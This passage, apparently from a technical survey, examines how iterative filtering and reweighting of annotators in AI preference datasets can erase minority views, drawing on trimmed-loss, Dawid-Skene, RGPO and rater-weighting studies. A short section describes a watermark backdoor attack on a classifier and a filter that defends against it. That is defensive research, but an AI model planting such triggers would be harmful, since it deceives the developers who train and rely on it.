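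Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, found a similar effect in a system where nobody filters the data. In their model, users quit a service more often when its predictions are poor for them, and the developer retrains on the users who stay. In one example, the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for another of equal size. Predicting 0 treats the groups equally and is a fixed point, but it is unstable under the paper's quitting rule, so any small imbalance grows. At the only other fixed points, the prediction exactly matches one group's answer. In a separate simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds almost all the data came from one of them. The annotator loop has a similar unstable point. With 50 people in each group, the model has no preference on contested comparisons,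 and a small sampling imbalance determines which group the threshold then removes.

### Methods that reweight annotators

Many methods reweight annotators instead of removing them, usually through expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the right answers from the annotators' reliability and estimating their reliability from those answers. *Learning from Imperfect Annotations* (2020) warns that this procedure finds only a local optimum, so the first estimate can affect the result, and it uses a majority vote for that estimate. A majority vote is a sensible choice if the disagreements are mistakes, but in the two-group example it decides the contested comparisons in group A's favor.

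How often the starting point affects the result seems to depend on the data. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimated the reliability of language models acting as judges, using 25 starting points on each of ten splits of the data. In one setting, 247 of the 250 runs reached the same solution. In another, where the estimate used single answers, on at least one split the default starting point led to a solution that fitted the data less well than the one most random starting points reached. The judges were not human, and a second solution does not necessarily reflect a second opinion among them.

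*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the annotator loop. It trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method estimates the probability that each label is correct from the current model's prediction and the annotator's reliability so far, then sets each annotator's new reliability to the average of these probabilities across their labels. If a label is probably wrong by this estimate, training pushes the model toward the response that the annotator rejected, rather than only giving the label less weight, so a distrusted dissenter's labels can end up counting as support for the majority.

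Cao and colleagues tried this on a dataset with 227 human annotators. The method rated most of them as reliable and discounted the labels of the rest. The resulting version of Llama 3 8B won 41.1% of comparisons judged by a language model, after an adjustment for length, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. It is unclear from this result whether the annotators whose labels were discounted were careless or held a different view. The team also tested whether the method recovers known reliabilities by adding artificial noise to the labels, but this imitates mistakes rather than a group with a consistent opinion. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable, though they saw no such failure when starting from models that already behaved well.

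These methods assume that every comparison has one correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) states this assumption, even though it describes annotator disagreement as especially common on controversial or subjective topics.

Weighting raters does not have to lead to a takeover. In *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, Laureti, Moret and colleagues estimate each item's quality as a weighted average of its ratings, give more weight to raters whose ratings are close to those averages, and repeat both steps. In their main version, a rater's weight is one divided by the average squared distance between their ratings and the averages. If the annotators in the two-group example never made mistakes, this rule would have two stable end points, each giving one group all the weight, because a group that matches the averages perfectly has a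 distance of zero.

de Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, subtract the distance from a constant instead, and they prove that their rule has a single solution if the constant is large enough to keep every weight from going negative. They remark that the several possible solutions of the earlier rule could be of interest if they reflected "two opinion trends". Applied to the two-group example, with ratings of 0 and 1 and a constant of 0.30, the subtraction rule ends with about 69% of the weighted contested labels favoring A, whichever group the seed favored. That still overstates A's support, which was 58%, but group B keeps a voice.

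In their own tests, they added 237 random raters to 943 real people who had rated films. A single round of filtering separated the two groups poorly, but repeated rounds separated them well. Developers therefore have a good reason to run such a loop more than once when the problem is spam.

### Why the dissenters do not come back

Rescoring everyone from time to time does not correct wrong removals if it uses the same scoring method. At the fixed point that favors A, a removed B annotator scores 0.66 and still misses the threshold of 0.70. If the score is the average loss, the B annotator has an even weaker case for readmission than they had for staying, because their loss rose from 0.48 before the removals to 0.85 under the final model. Shen and Sanghavi's procedure reconsiders every sample in every round, and its outcome can still depend on where it starts. Rescoring can help only if it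 uses a standard that the removals have not altered.

As long as the developer keeps the old labels, someone could recount them. A recount can't recover the missing views on new comparisons, because only the retained annotators label them. If the developer also uses the current model to screen applicants, members of group B fail the screening for the same reason that their predecessors failed the filter. A dispute on a new topic will then produce labels from one side only. Test comparisons labeled by the same pool do not reveal the problem, since these annotators agree with the model 90% of the time.

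Hashimoto and colleagues describe this loss of evidence among users, where people who give up on a speech recognizer that misunderstands their accent stop supplying recordings of it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) models a program that sends police to the neighborhoods where it predicts crime and then learns from what those officers find. The program can keep sending them to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. In the model, reports from residents weaken the loop but cannot end it unless someone also changes how the program uses its data. Complaints from chatbot users might have a similar effect on a reward model's feedback loop. The analogy is loose because the police data depend on where the officers go, while the annotator data depend on who the annotators are.

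### Removing people or removing answers

Many filters delete individual responses but keep the annotators who gave them. To compare this with removing annotators, take 1,000 labels from the original pool in the two-group example, 300 of them on contested comparisons. Removing group B deletes 400 labels, including 108 careful choices on contested comparisons and 252 good labels on comparisons where everyone wanted the same thing.

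A filter that deletes each label that conflicts with the model's prediction removes only 196 labels. Of these, 88 are slips, 70 on shared comparisons and 18 by group A on contested ones. The other 108 are the same careful choices by group B as before. This filter wastes less data, but it removes the minority's view more completely and in a single round. Every remaining contested label favors group A's view, compared with 90% after the removal of group B, so a larger score difference always fits those labels better. All 40 members of B are still annotators, so a developer who checked the list of annotators would find it as varied as before.

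Filtering individual responses also affects annotators who would pass a threshold. An annotator who conflicts with the model on only 10% of comparisons scores 0.82 and keeps the job, but the filter discards 90% of their answers on those comparisons.

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly checked individual labels used to train a reward model that judges responses about images. Several reward models first voted on each comparison, and the team reversed the labels that most strongly conflicted with the votes. The team then kept every comparison whose label matched the current model's preference, sent the rest to a panel of AI models to be judged again, retrained the model and repeated the process. Adding five public datasets without this process lowered overall accuracy on three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. With the process, accuracy rose to 80.0% after the first iteration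 and 80.5% after the second.

The gain over untreated data is large, but the second iteration also added new datasets, so repetition alone may not explain the last half point. On the smallest benchmark, which has 170 items, the untreated data gave better results (92.9% against 89.4%). The matching step also rechecks a label only if it contradicts the model, so it misses errors that the label and the model share.

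*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) selects comparisons on a large scale by their consistency with two reward models, without further human supervision at that stage. One of the two models was trained only on human-verified labels, so the selection depends partly on information from outside the loop. An earlier stage does the opposite of filtering by looking for comparisons similar to those the model gets wrong and collecting new labels for them.

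### A threshold or a quota

If ten spam annotators join the two-group pool, they score 0.50, so a threshold of 0.60 removes only them. The next round removes no one, and the loop has reached a fixed point that includes both groups. Filtering can therefore stop in the right place, but only if the developer sets the threshold below 0.66, a limit that depends on the contested share, which the developer may not know. The lower threshold also keeps an A annotator who is only 70% accurate while removing an equally inaccurate member of B, who scores 0.58.

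A quota has no such stopping point. If the developer removes the ten lowest-scoring annotators in every round, the first round removes exactly the ten spam annotators and looks like a complete success. The next four rounds remove group B. After that, the rule removes careful members of group A who scored low by chance. If each member has labeled 100 comparisons, removing the ten lowest scorers of the 60 raises measured agreement from 90% to about 91%, although the annotators who remain are no more accurate than those removed.

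Shen and Sanghavi found that discarding too much data can be worse than not filtering at all. They trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits, of which 90% had correct labels and the rest had systematic errors. Without a filter, it reached 92.4% accuracy. Keeping 85% of the images in each round raised this slightly to 92.7%, but accuracy fell to 91.1% when they kept 80% and to 90.6% when they kept 75%.

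## When does the loop find the truth?

Filtering helped much more when the digit labels were worse. With only 60% of the labels correct, Shen and Sanghavi raised the same classifier's accuracy from 66.7% to 85.0% by repeatedly discarding the images it fitted worst and retraining it on the rest. A classifier trained only on the correctly labeled images reached 92.4%, so the filter closed about 70% of the gap without a list of the wrong labels. Such results depend on each image showing one particular digit, so that any other label is a mistake.

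### Trimmed loss

Ordinary training minimizes the total loss over all the labels. The trimmed loss counts only a share q of them, and the developer chooses both the model θ and the retained set S to make it as small as possible:

minimize over θ and S: the sum of loss(θ, label) over the labels in S, where S holds a share q of all labels.

An exact solution is usually impractical to compute because the best set of labels and the best model depend on each other, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to keep just 60 labels out of 100. Shen and Sanghavi's loop therefore alternates between choosing the set with the model held fixed and refitting the model with the set held fixed. If each refit is exact, neither step can raise the trimmed loss, even when the loop is converging on a wrong answer.

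The method works only if the first fit, however poor, gives correct labels a lower loss than wrong ones. Shen and Sanghavi observed this pattern in several kinds of damaged dataset, especially early in training. In the digit experiment, all the mislabeled images of a given digit received the same wrong label. Such systematic errors are harder to handle than random ones, but six labels in ten were still right. Repeating the filtering also mattered, since a single round reached only 74.3%.

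The researchers added the errors themselves, so they knew how many there were. They kept 55% of the labels, just under the share that were correct. Keeping 50% worked slightly better (85.9%) and keeping 45% worked worse (79.8%). A developer with real comparisons would have to guess or estimate the share of correct labels.

Shen and Sanghavi also prove a guarantee for linear regression that holds even if the bad answers are arbitrary. If the clean share is above a threshold (a constant the theorem does not specify) and q is below the clean share, each round at least halves the distance between the fitted model and the true one, until measurement noise dominates. When the measurements are noisy, some error remains even with more data.

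Correct labels do not always have to be a majority, because wrong labels do much more harm when they agree with each other than when they are scattered. With random errors and only 30% of the digit labels correct, the classifier reached 80.9% without a filter and 84.5% with one. The wrong labels were spread over nine other digits, about 8% on each, so the correct label was still by far the most common. A comparison has only two options, so wrong answers cannot scatter this way, but random clicks still split evenly between the two. If 70% of annotators clicked at random and the other 30% were right 90% of the time, 62% of the labels would still be correct.

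A filter can still remove wrong labels that agree with one another if there are few of them. Shen and Sanghavi tested it against a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a watermark to some training images and gives them all the same false label, so that the classifier learns to associate the watermark with that label. After ordinary training, the classifier gave the attacker's label to between 96% and 98% of watermarked test images. With the filter, it did so for at most 1.3%. The altered training images are a small group of examples that are consistent with one another and at odds with the rest, and the developer wants to remove them. Labels from a small group of annotators who share an opinion can fit the same description, and the developer can't tell the two cases apart from the loss.

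### Data with more than one right answer

Now suppose the data come from two groups, each following its own linear rule without noise. If q is smaller than both groups' shares, each rule perfectly fits a set taken entirely from its own group, with a trimmed loss of zero. The objective therefore doesn't favor the larger group, and even a developer who could solve it exactly would have no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

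The starting point can therefore decide the outcome. Shen and Sanghavi measure how close it must be using d₁, the distance from the current model to one group's rule, and d₂, the distance from the current model to the nearest other rule. Suppose the developer keeps a share q of the data and the group supplies more than that share. Then, apart from noise, each round multiplies d₁ by at most a constant times d₁/d₂, so the procedure approaches the group's rule if the initial ratio is small enough. The limit on that ratio is never above 1, and for small q it shrinks roughly in proportion to q/(1 − q), so a developer who keeps a small share of the data must start closer to the intended rule.

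Starting from a fit to all the data gives the majority an advantage. If two groups make up 60% and 40% of the data and have similar inputs, the least-squares fit lies 60% of the way from the smaller group's rule to the larger group's. The ratio is then 0.67 for the larger group and 1.5 for the smaller, so the guarantee can apply only to the larger group.

The image generator from the previous section shows how completely a minority can disappear. Shen and Sanghavi also ran it on a mixture of 80% digits and 20% clothing, with these results:

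| Round | Digits among the selected images |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80% |
| 1 | 76.8% |
| 2 | 92.0% |
| 3 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 100% |

The first round slightly increased the share of clothing, but by the fifth round no clothing was left. A researcher who had stopped after the first round might have concluded that the filter was harmless to the minority.

The loop does not always settle on the larger group. When digits made up only 60% of the mixture, the generator was still producing clothing after five rounds, and the paper reports that the procedure was by then tending to filter out the digits. The only evidence is a panel of sample images from one illustrative run, so this may be rare. The linear theorem does not cover image generators, and the paper does not explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that neural networks fit some kinds of data more easily than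 others, regardless of how common they are.

The dependence on the starting point can also be useful. To recover every rule in a mixture, Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, run the procedure from many starting points, so that each run settles on a nearby rule, and check each result before accepting it. The number of starting points needed grows exponentially with the number of groups, which is manageable for two or three. The developer must also keep a smaller share of the data than the smallest group supplies, rather than as much clean data as possible. Even then, the smallest group may be impossible to recover if there are as many corrupted samples as it has members, because the corruption could have hit every member. Similarly, enough careless annotation could make a small group's opinion impossible to recover, even without a filter.

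### Weighting raters by distance from the average

Iterative filtering of raters replaces the choice between keeping and discarding with a sliding scale. In the version by de Kerchove and Van Dooren, E_ij is rater i's rating of item j, and each round computes three quantities:

- the item's score, r_j = (sum over raters of T_i × E_ij) / (sum over raters of T_i)
- the rater's distance from the scores, d_i = the average of (E_ij − r_j)² over the items that i rated
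- the rater's new weight, T_i = c − d_i

All weights start equal. The constant c controls how severe the method is. If c is very large, every rater has almost the same weight and the scores are close to plain averages.

If c is large enough, the starting point does not affect the result, because each round climbs a function with only one peak. In a later chapter, *A voting system with a fixed point*, De Kerchove and Van Dooren plot how the single peak is replaced by several as the penalty for distance increases. The result can then depend on the starting point.

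The method protects scores well against spam. De Kerchove and Van Dooren added 237 spammers to the film data who gave the lowest rating to every film except one favorite. This shifted the films' plain averages by a total of 638 points, but the weighted scores by only 267. With random raters, the totals were 259 and 182, a smaller improvement.

Even when the loop has only one solution, that solution can be inaccurate. In the two-group example, a constant of 0.30 put group A's support at 69% when the true figure was 58%. A constant of 1 lowers the estimate to 59%, but someone who clicks at random then keeps about 72% of the weight of a careful member of group A. The rule applies the same distance measure to dissenters and spammers, so a version mild enough to leave dissenters alone does little about spam.

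De Kerchove and Van Dooren acknowledge in their chapter that the main criticism of their method is that it "discriminates marginal evaluators". They add that, under a rule with several fixed points, a marginal group could keep its standing if it had enough members. They still think a single score per item is more useful in most settings, such as the reputation of online buyers and sellers. That seems right for sellers, since whether a parcel arrived is a matter of fact, but it is less convincing for the film ratings on which they tested the method.

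Some systems define reliability as agreement. In *Rating through Voting*, Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012) define a voter's trustworthiness as how closely the person's votes match the community's sentiment. They weight each vote by the voter's trustworthiness raised to a power. They found that powers below 1.5 gave too little protection against groups who conspire to move a score, while large powers marginalized many honest voters, so they settled on 2. Because they define trustworthiness as agreement, the loop is almost certain to find people who count as trustworthy. They made one comparison with an outside standard. Where their film scores differed from IMDb's, they almost always moved toward the professional critics' scores on Rotten Tomatoes. This is some evidence of quality if critics are the right judges, but otherwise shows only that the method favors critics' taste.

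### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their model treats the right answer to each item as a hidden quantity and estimates it together with those rates. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies this model to comparisons of AI responses.

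RGPO allows three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Each annotator i has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, in which C_i(t, k) is the probability that the annotator gives label k when the true preference is t. An annotator who often avoids choosing has high values in the tie column. The method also estimates π(t), how common each true preference is overall. It then alternates between the two steps of expectation maximization.

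The first step estimates the true preference for each comparison j from the labels y_ij:

γ_j(t) is proportional to π(t) × the product of C_i(t, y_ij) over the annotators who labeled j.

Here γ_j(t) is the probability that the true preference is t, scaled so that the three probabilities add up to 1. The second step re-estimates the annotators from those probabilities:

C_i(t, k) = (sum of γ_j(t) over the comparisons that i labeled k) / (sum of γ_j(t) over all comparisons that i labeled),

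and sets π(t) to the average of γ_j(t). An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of giving the correct label.

On the pet question, seven annotators are on one side and three on the other. If we leave out ties, and the current estimate is that everyone is 70% accurate and both answers are equally common overall, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1. The first step therefore gives that answer a probability of 97%. This is the right conclusion if the question has a correct answer and the annotators make their mistakes independently. If they are divided over values, there is no hidden answer to be 97% sure of. Asking more people makes the problem worse, because a 70–30 split gives a probability of practically 100%.

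The paper describes the latent preference as a statistical summary that is not meant to force a single objectively correct answer. That fairly describes how a developer might use the number, but the calculation still counts every departure from the estimated preference as an error.

Each pair of steps either raises the likelihood (the probability of the observed labels under the model) or leaves it unchanged, and the procedure converges to a local optimum. In the two-group example, it can settle on either group's view. The majority's view has the higher likelihood, but the procedure can settle on the minority's view if its starting point favors the minority. If it settles on the majority's view, a careful member of group B has an estimated accuracy of 66%, and their vote counts about 30% as much as a group A member's. This lower weight applies even to comparisons on which the groups agree,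 because the model uses a single confusion matrix for each annotator across all topics.

RGPO then uses the estimates to choose its training data. It drops comparisons for which a tie is the most probable true preference, and gives more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree. By the published formula, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50, so the split one still counts for more than half as much. Dropping ties has a larger effect. RGPO classed 29% of comparisons as ties in MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, and 32% in data from HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in both when the annotators' answers were combined without weights. Dropping a contested comparison avoids declaring a winner, but the trained model then learns nothing from the annotators about that comparison, not even that they disagreed.

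The researchers tested RGPO with training methods that, like RE-PO, use no separate reward model. With one common method, direct preference optimization, and the MultiPref data, it had these effects:

| Model and benchmark | Without RGPO | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 50.8% | 52.0% |
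| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 78.2% | 77.1% |

The figures are win rates against older GPT-4 models. Most other combinations of model, data and training method also improved, some by much more. The reliability estimates seem to matter, because removing them while keeping the weighting by agreement brought the first result back down to 35.8%. Dropping the labels that annotators said they weren't confident in gave 36.1%.

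These tests could not have revealed the loss of a minority view. On both benchmarks, a language model picks the winner and the results are averaged into a single score. A chatbot that suited most people and ignored a consistent minority could score higher than one that reflected both groups' views. The researchers did not ask the annotators with low reliability scores what they thought of the trained models, or check whether those annotators tended to disagree on the same subjects. They did find that the lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few comparisons, which suggests a lack of data more than carelessness or dissent.

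The HelpSteer2 results raise another doubt because the dataset does not identify its annotators. The researchers instead treated each position in the list of annotations as a separate person, which gave them six "annotators". RGPO still improved most results. The paper reports that the six positions differ systematically in how they score, so they may carry some information. Even so, it is hard to credit these gains to knowledge of which individuals are reliable, and some may come from dropping close comparisons.

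RGPO re-estimates reliability many times, but on a fixed set of labels. It does not remove annotators, collect new labels from those who remain, or start another cycle from the trained model. The results therefore support this kind of estimation as a way to clean a finished dataset, but provide little evidence about repeated filtering rounds.

### When the reliable annotators may be a minority

Everything so far requires either that good labels are the most common or that the loop starts close to them. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can do when neither holds. It assumes that a known share of the data comes from the source of interest, and nothing about the rest. If that share is one half, the other half could be a copy of the genuine data with every value shifted by the same amount. No method could then tell from the data alone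 which half is genuine.

List-decodable learning, an idea from earlier work on clustering, returns a short list of candidate models and guarantees that at least one is accurate. If a tenth of the data is genuine, the list might hold ten candidates or a small power of ten. This works for many problems because bad data can do little harm when they resemble the good data, and they form a separate cluster when they pull the answer far away.

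A developer can then use a little trusted data to choose among the candidates. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Suppose the developer has one candidate for each group in the two-group example, and a trusted judge who makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the judge labels five comparisons on which the candidates disagree, and the developer picks the candidate that matches most of those labels, the choice will be right 99% of the time. Those five labels would cost far less than collecting the original dataset.

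*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) presents a version for raters. The reliable raters, who may be a minority, roughly agree with the project's manager about which items are better. Everyone else may lie or conspire. Because the reliable raters agree with one another, they form one large cluster. If they are at least 20% of the pool, at most five separate clusters can be that large, and the manager can rate a few items to see which one matches. The manager's ratings are necessary because dishonest raters could imitate the pattern of honest ratings with the items shuffled.

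The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the size of the project. For the manager to find the better half of the items with an average quality loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the main term in the formula is about 200 ratings. If 40% of raters are reliable, the corresponding term for each rater is more than 300,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings required from each rater could probably be lowered. The theorem shows that the approach is possible in principle, but a developer could not simply follow it as it stands.

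In this theory, "reliable" means agreeing with the trusted answers, so it applies to opinions as well as facts. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical survey of customers' preferences that does not record who the customers are. It shows how to recover nearly all of one demographic group's preferences by combining the survey with that group's answers to a small, fixed number of randomly chosen items. If more than one-sixteenth of the respondents share the group's views and answer without error, each respondent needs to rate only four items. In the worst case, the number of respondents needed grows with the fourth power of the number of items, reaching about a trillion for 1,000 items. It is far smaller if the misleading answers cannot be tailored to the rest of the survey.

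Whose view wins therefore depends on who gives the trusted answers. If the developers give them, the chosen model will be the one closest to the developers' views, which is appropriate when annotators are standing in for the developers. But no single trusted judge can tell developers what the public thinks. In the two-group example, they would need answers from about 100 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of identifying which side of the contested comparisons has more support. Even then, a model of either group alone would misdescribe a divided public. Developers can avoid choosing between groups by using a model that represents several at once.

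### Conditions for trusting the loop

The theory supports repeated filtering only if the comparisons have answers that do not depend on who is asked. Examples include which of two proofs is valid and which of two responses follows a written company policy. Most datasets mix such comparisons with matters of taste, so a developer may be justified in trusting the loop for only part of a dataset.

The loop can find the truth only if correct labels outnumber any set of wrong labels that agree with each other. If most annotators share a misconception, the loop will discard the few who know better, such as a pharmacist among nine laypeople, even when the question has a factual answer. Correct labels must outnumber wrong ones in this way on each kind of comparison, because a large majority of correct labels on easy questions does not protect the few correct ones on hard questions.

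The first model must also be closer to the truth than to any consistent alternative, and the developer must stop before the filter removes more than the bad data. All of these conditions are plausible when the bad data is random spam on factual questions. Several rounds can then work much better than one, as they did for the digits and for the random film raters.

The usual quality measures do not establish any of these conditions, as the two-group example showed. Reaching the same result from many starting points is somewhat better evidence, because it makes the result less likely to depend on where the loop started. But the mild rule for weighting raters always passes that test, and it still overstated the majority's support. To check whether the result is right, the developer needs some answers from outside the loop and must decide whose answers to use.

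## Which annotators do filters remove in practice?

To see whom a filter removes, researchers need a dataset that already identifies the spam annotators by other means. Such datasets are rare because teams tend not to keep the spam answers they remove. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. They rejected the comparison datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 because neither records which annotators were spammers.

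In the first usable dataset, DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a 3-point scale. Its creators had marked 19 (15%) as spam. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of online work on a 7-point scale, and 40 (19%) were marked as spam. The creators reportedly relied on a mix of attention checks, manual review, labeling behavior and data such as time spent, so some of the marks may be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues tested only the step in which a filter picks people to remove. They did not train a reward model, and neither dataset contains comparisons between two responses.

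### Three filters

Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators by three reliability scores and removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked ones. As a baseline, they also removed annotators at random.

The simplest score is average kappa, which is an annotator's Cohen's kappa with each of the others, averaged.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a statistical model that, like Dawid and Skene's, treats the right answers as hidden quantities. It assumes that annotator j gives the right answer with probability θ_j, called the annotator's competence, and otherwise spams by drawing a label from a personal distribution ζ_j. If the right answer is t, then

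P(label k) = θ_j × (1 if k = t, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ_j) × ζ_j(k).

MACE estimates the right answers together with each annotator's competence and spamming habits. It has no category for a careful annotator with a different opinion. In the two-group example, if the estimated right answers match group A's view and everyone's spamming habit is an even split, a careful member of group A has a competence of 0.80 and a careful member of group B has 0.32. A group A annotator who gets 30% of comparisons wrong has 0.40, more than the careful member of group B has.

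Researchers designed CrowdTruth to use disagreement between annotators as information. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, describe how it measures the ambiguity of items as well as the quality of annotators. In the version that Fleisig and colleagues tested, an annotator's score is their pairwise agreement with other annotators multiplied by their agreement with everyone else's combined answer. Disagreement on an ambiguous item counts for less, and agreement with a highly rated annotator counts for more. Because the scores depend on each other, the method recalculates them until they stabilize. This creates a feedback loop within the scoring, although it removes no annotators while it runs.

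Dumitrache and colleagues flag as spam anyone whose agreement falls more than one standard deviation below the average for the task. They say they want to find people who disagree constantly, without penalizing disagreement with the majority. But a minority that consistently disagrees on contested comparisons can fit that description. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule also flags about 16% of annotators, even in a pool with no spam. They checked a sample of the results by hand, which may have caught some wrong removals. Fleisig and colleagues used the CrowdTruth score but not this cutoff.

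### What the filters removed

Detection accuracy is the share of annotators whom a filter correctly classifies as spam or not spam. A filter that removes nobody has an accuracy of 85% in DICES-350 and 81% in the worker survey. Removing a spam annotator raises accuracy by as much as removing a genuine one lowers it, so a filter does better than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spam annotators.

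On DICES-350, average kappa and MACE passed this test when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. They did best at 2–4%, or roughly three to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline. On the worker survey, no filter beat the baseline at any cutoff, so genuine annotators always made up at least half of those removed. Fleisig and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported 88% accuracy for a CrowdTruth filter, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of removing nobody.

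The researchers also measured how removing annotators changed the entropy of the labels, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and highest when the labels are evenly spread. On the pet question, a 7–3 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and removing one dissenter lowers it to 0.76. All three filters generally lowered entropy as they removed more people, and CrowdTruth lowered it most, even though it was designed to respect ambiguity. Random removal did not lower entropy.

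Lower entropy would be welcome if the lost variety had come from spam. To check whether it had, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label on each item among retained annotators with the average among everyone not marked as spam. The second average, which includes the dissenters, is the "true" label in their study. Every filter eventually moved the retained average away from it. On the worker survey, this error changed little until about 5% of the annotators had been removed, then rose. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased the error much sooner than the other filters did. Results were less clear for a measure of the whole spread of labels, which eventually rose on the survey but fluctuated on DICES-350.

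The researchers conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5% of annotators with these methods. At that level, even a perfect filter would leave at least 13 of the 19 spam annotators in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey. Developers who follow this advice accept that spam to keep the range of opinion, and they need another way to find it.

### Random spam and fixed spam

Most of the real spam annotators resembled the other annotators in their scores and in how varied their answers were. The datasets' creators may have wrongly marked some genuine annotators as spammers. The spam annotators who did stand out, mainly in DICES-350, gave unusually fixed answers that were less random than those of genuine annotators.

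Fleisig and colleagues repeated the test with artificial spam annotators. Some answered at random, and all three filters detected them well, with accuracy peaking when the number of annotators removed equaled the number of spam annotators. Others always gave the most common answer in the dataset. MACE identified these perfectly on DICES-350, but CrowdTruth and average kappa never beat the baseline there, and all three filters failed on the worker survey.

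An annotator who always gives the most common answer agrees with many people. Kappa corrects for chance, so such an annotator scores exactly zero with every colleague whose answers vary, but on subjective items some careful annotators may score as low or lower. MACE probably failed on the survey because most questions had the same most common answer. The fixed annotators, who always gave that answer, matched MACE's estimated truth every time, so it rated them as more competent than real people.

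These results weaken the case for agreement filters as a defense against spam. Such filters work best against random clicking, but the identifiable spam annotators in these two datasets did not click randomly. Two datasets are too few to show how common fixed answers are elsewhere. In comparison tasks, shuffling the responses should at least expose annotators who always click on the left.

### Filtering by self-consistency

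A developer can check whether each annotator's own answers are consistent, instead of comparing annotators with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this consistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, for which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They used one measure to count inconsistencies and a different one to filter annotators.

Two scores by the same person for very similar items counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for a pool of almost 44,000 pairs, but that pool presumably includes different responses to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores.

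In PluriHarms the rate was 36%, based on only seven pairs of prompts. This overstates unreliability, because the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

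Some of this inconsistency is hard to explain as considered opinion. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical response from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers interpreted 25 of these as cases where the person had no real preference, usually about something trivial such as a greeting, and 14 as cases where the person had formed a judgment on the spot and weighed things differently the next time.

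To filter annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme they computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings varied as much within a theme as across all themes. Most annotators had ratios below 1. The ratios formed a continuous range with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

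The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and across all annotators the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. They then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

The paper reports that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped, but an appendix gives counts instead. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If the percentage combines the two, removing only the less consistent half had a smaller effect.

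Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 annotators, but the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings.

### Why neither filter is neutral

An agreement filter tends to remove people with uncommon views. A self-consistency filter doesn't compare annotators with each other, so it cannot create the feedback loop, but it can still shift the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the average rating by roughly 7 points, about half the gap between the two halves. A developer would probably not have noticed this difference by comparing the demographics of the two halves.

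Whether the stricter result is more accurate depends on why the lenient annotators' ratings varied more. If they answered carelessly or had no settled opinion, the consistent half is a better guide to what people think. But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, and prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. One PluriHarms prompt asks which household items people misuse for self-injury, so that the asker can avoid the risks. An annotator who rates this prompt harmless and a request for self-injury methods very harmful will look less consistent than one who gives every mention of self-harm a high rating. The filter may therefore have favored people who judge by topic over people who judge by context. Having annotators rate the same prompts more than once would better separate these explanations.

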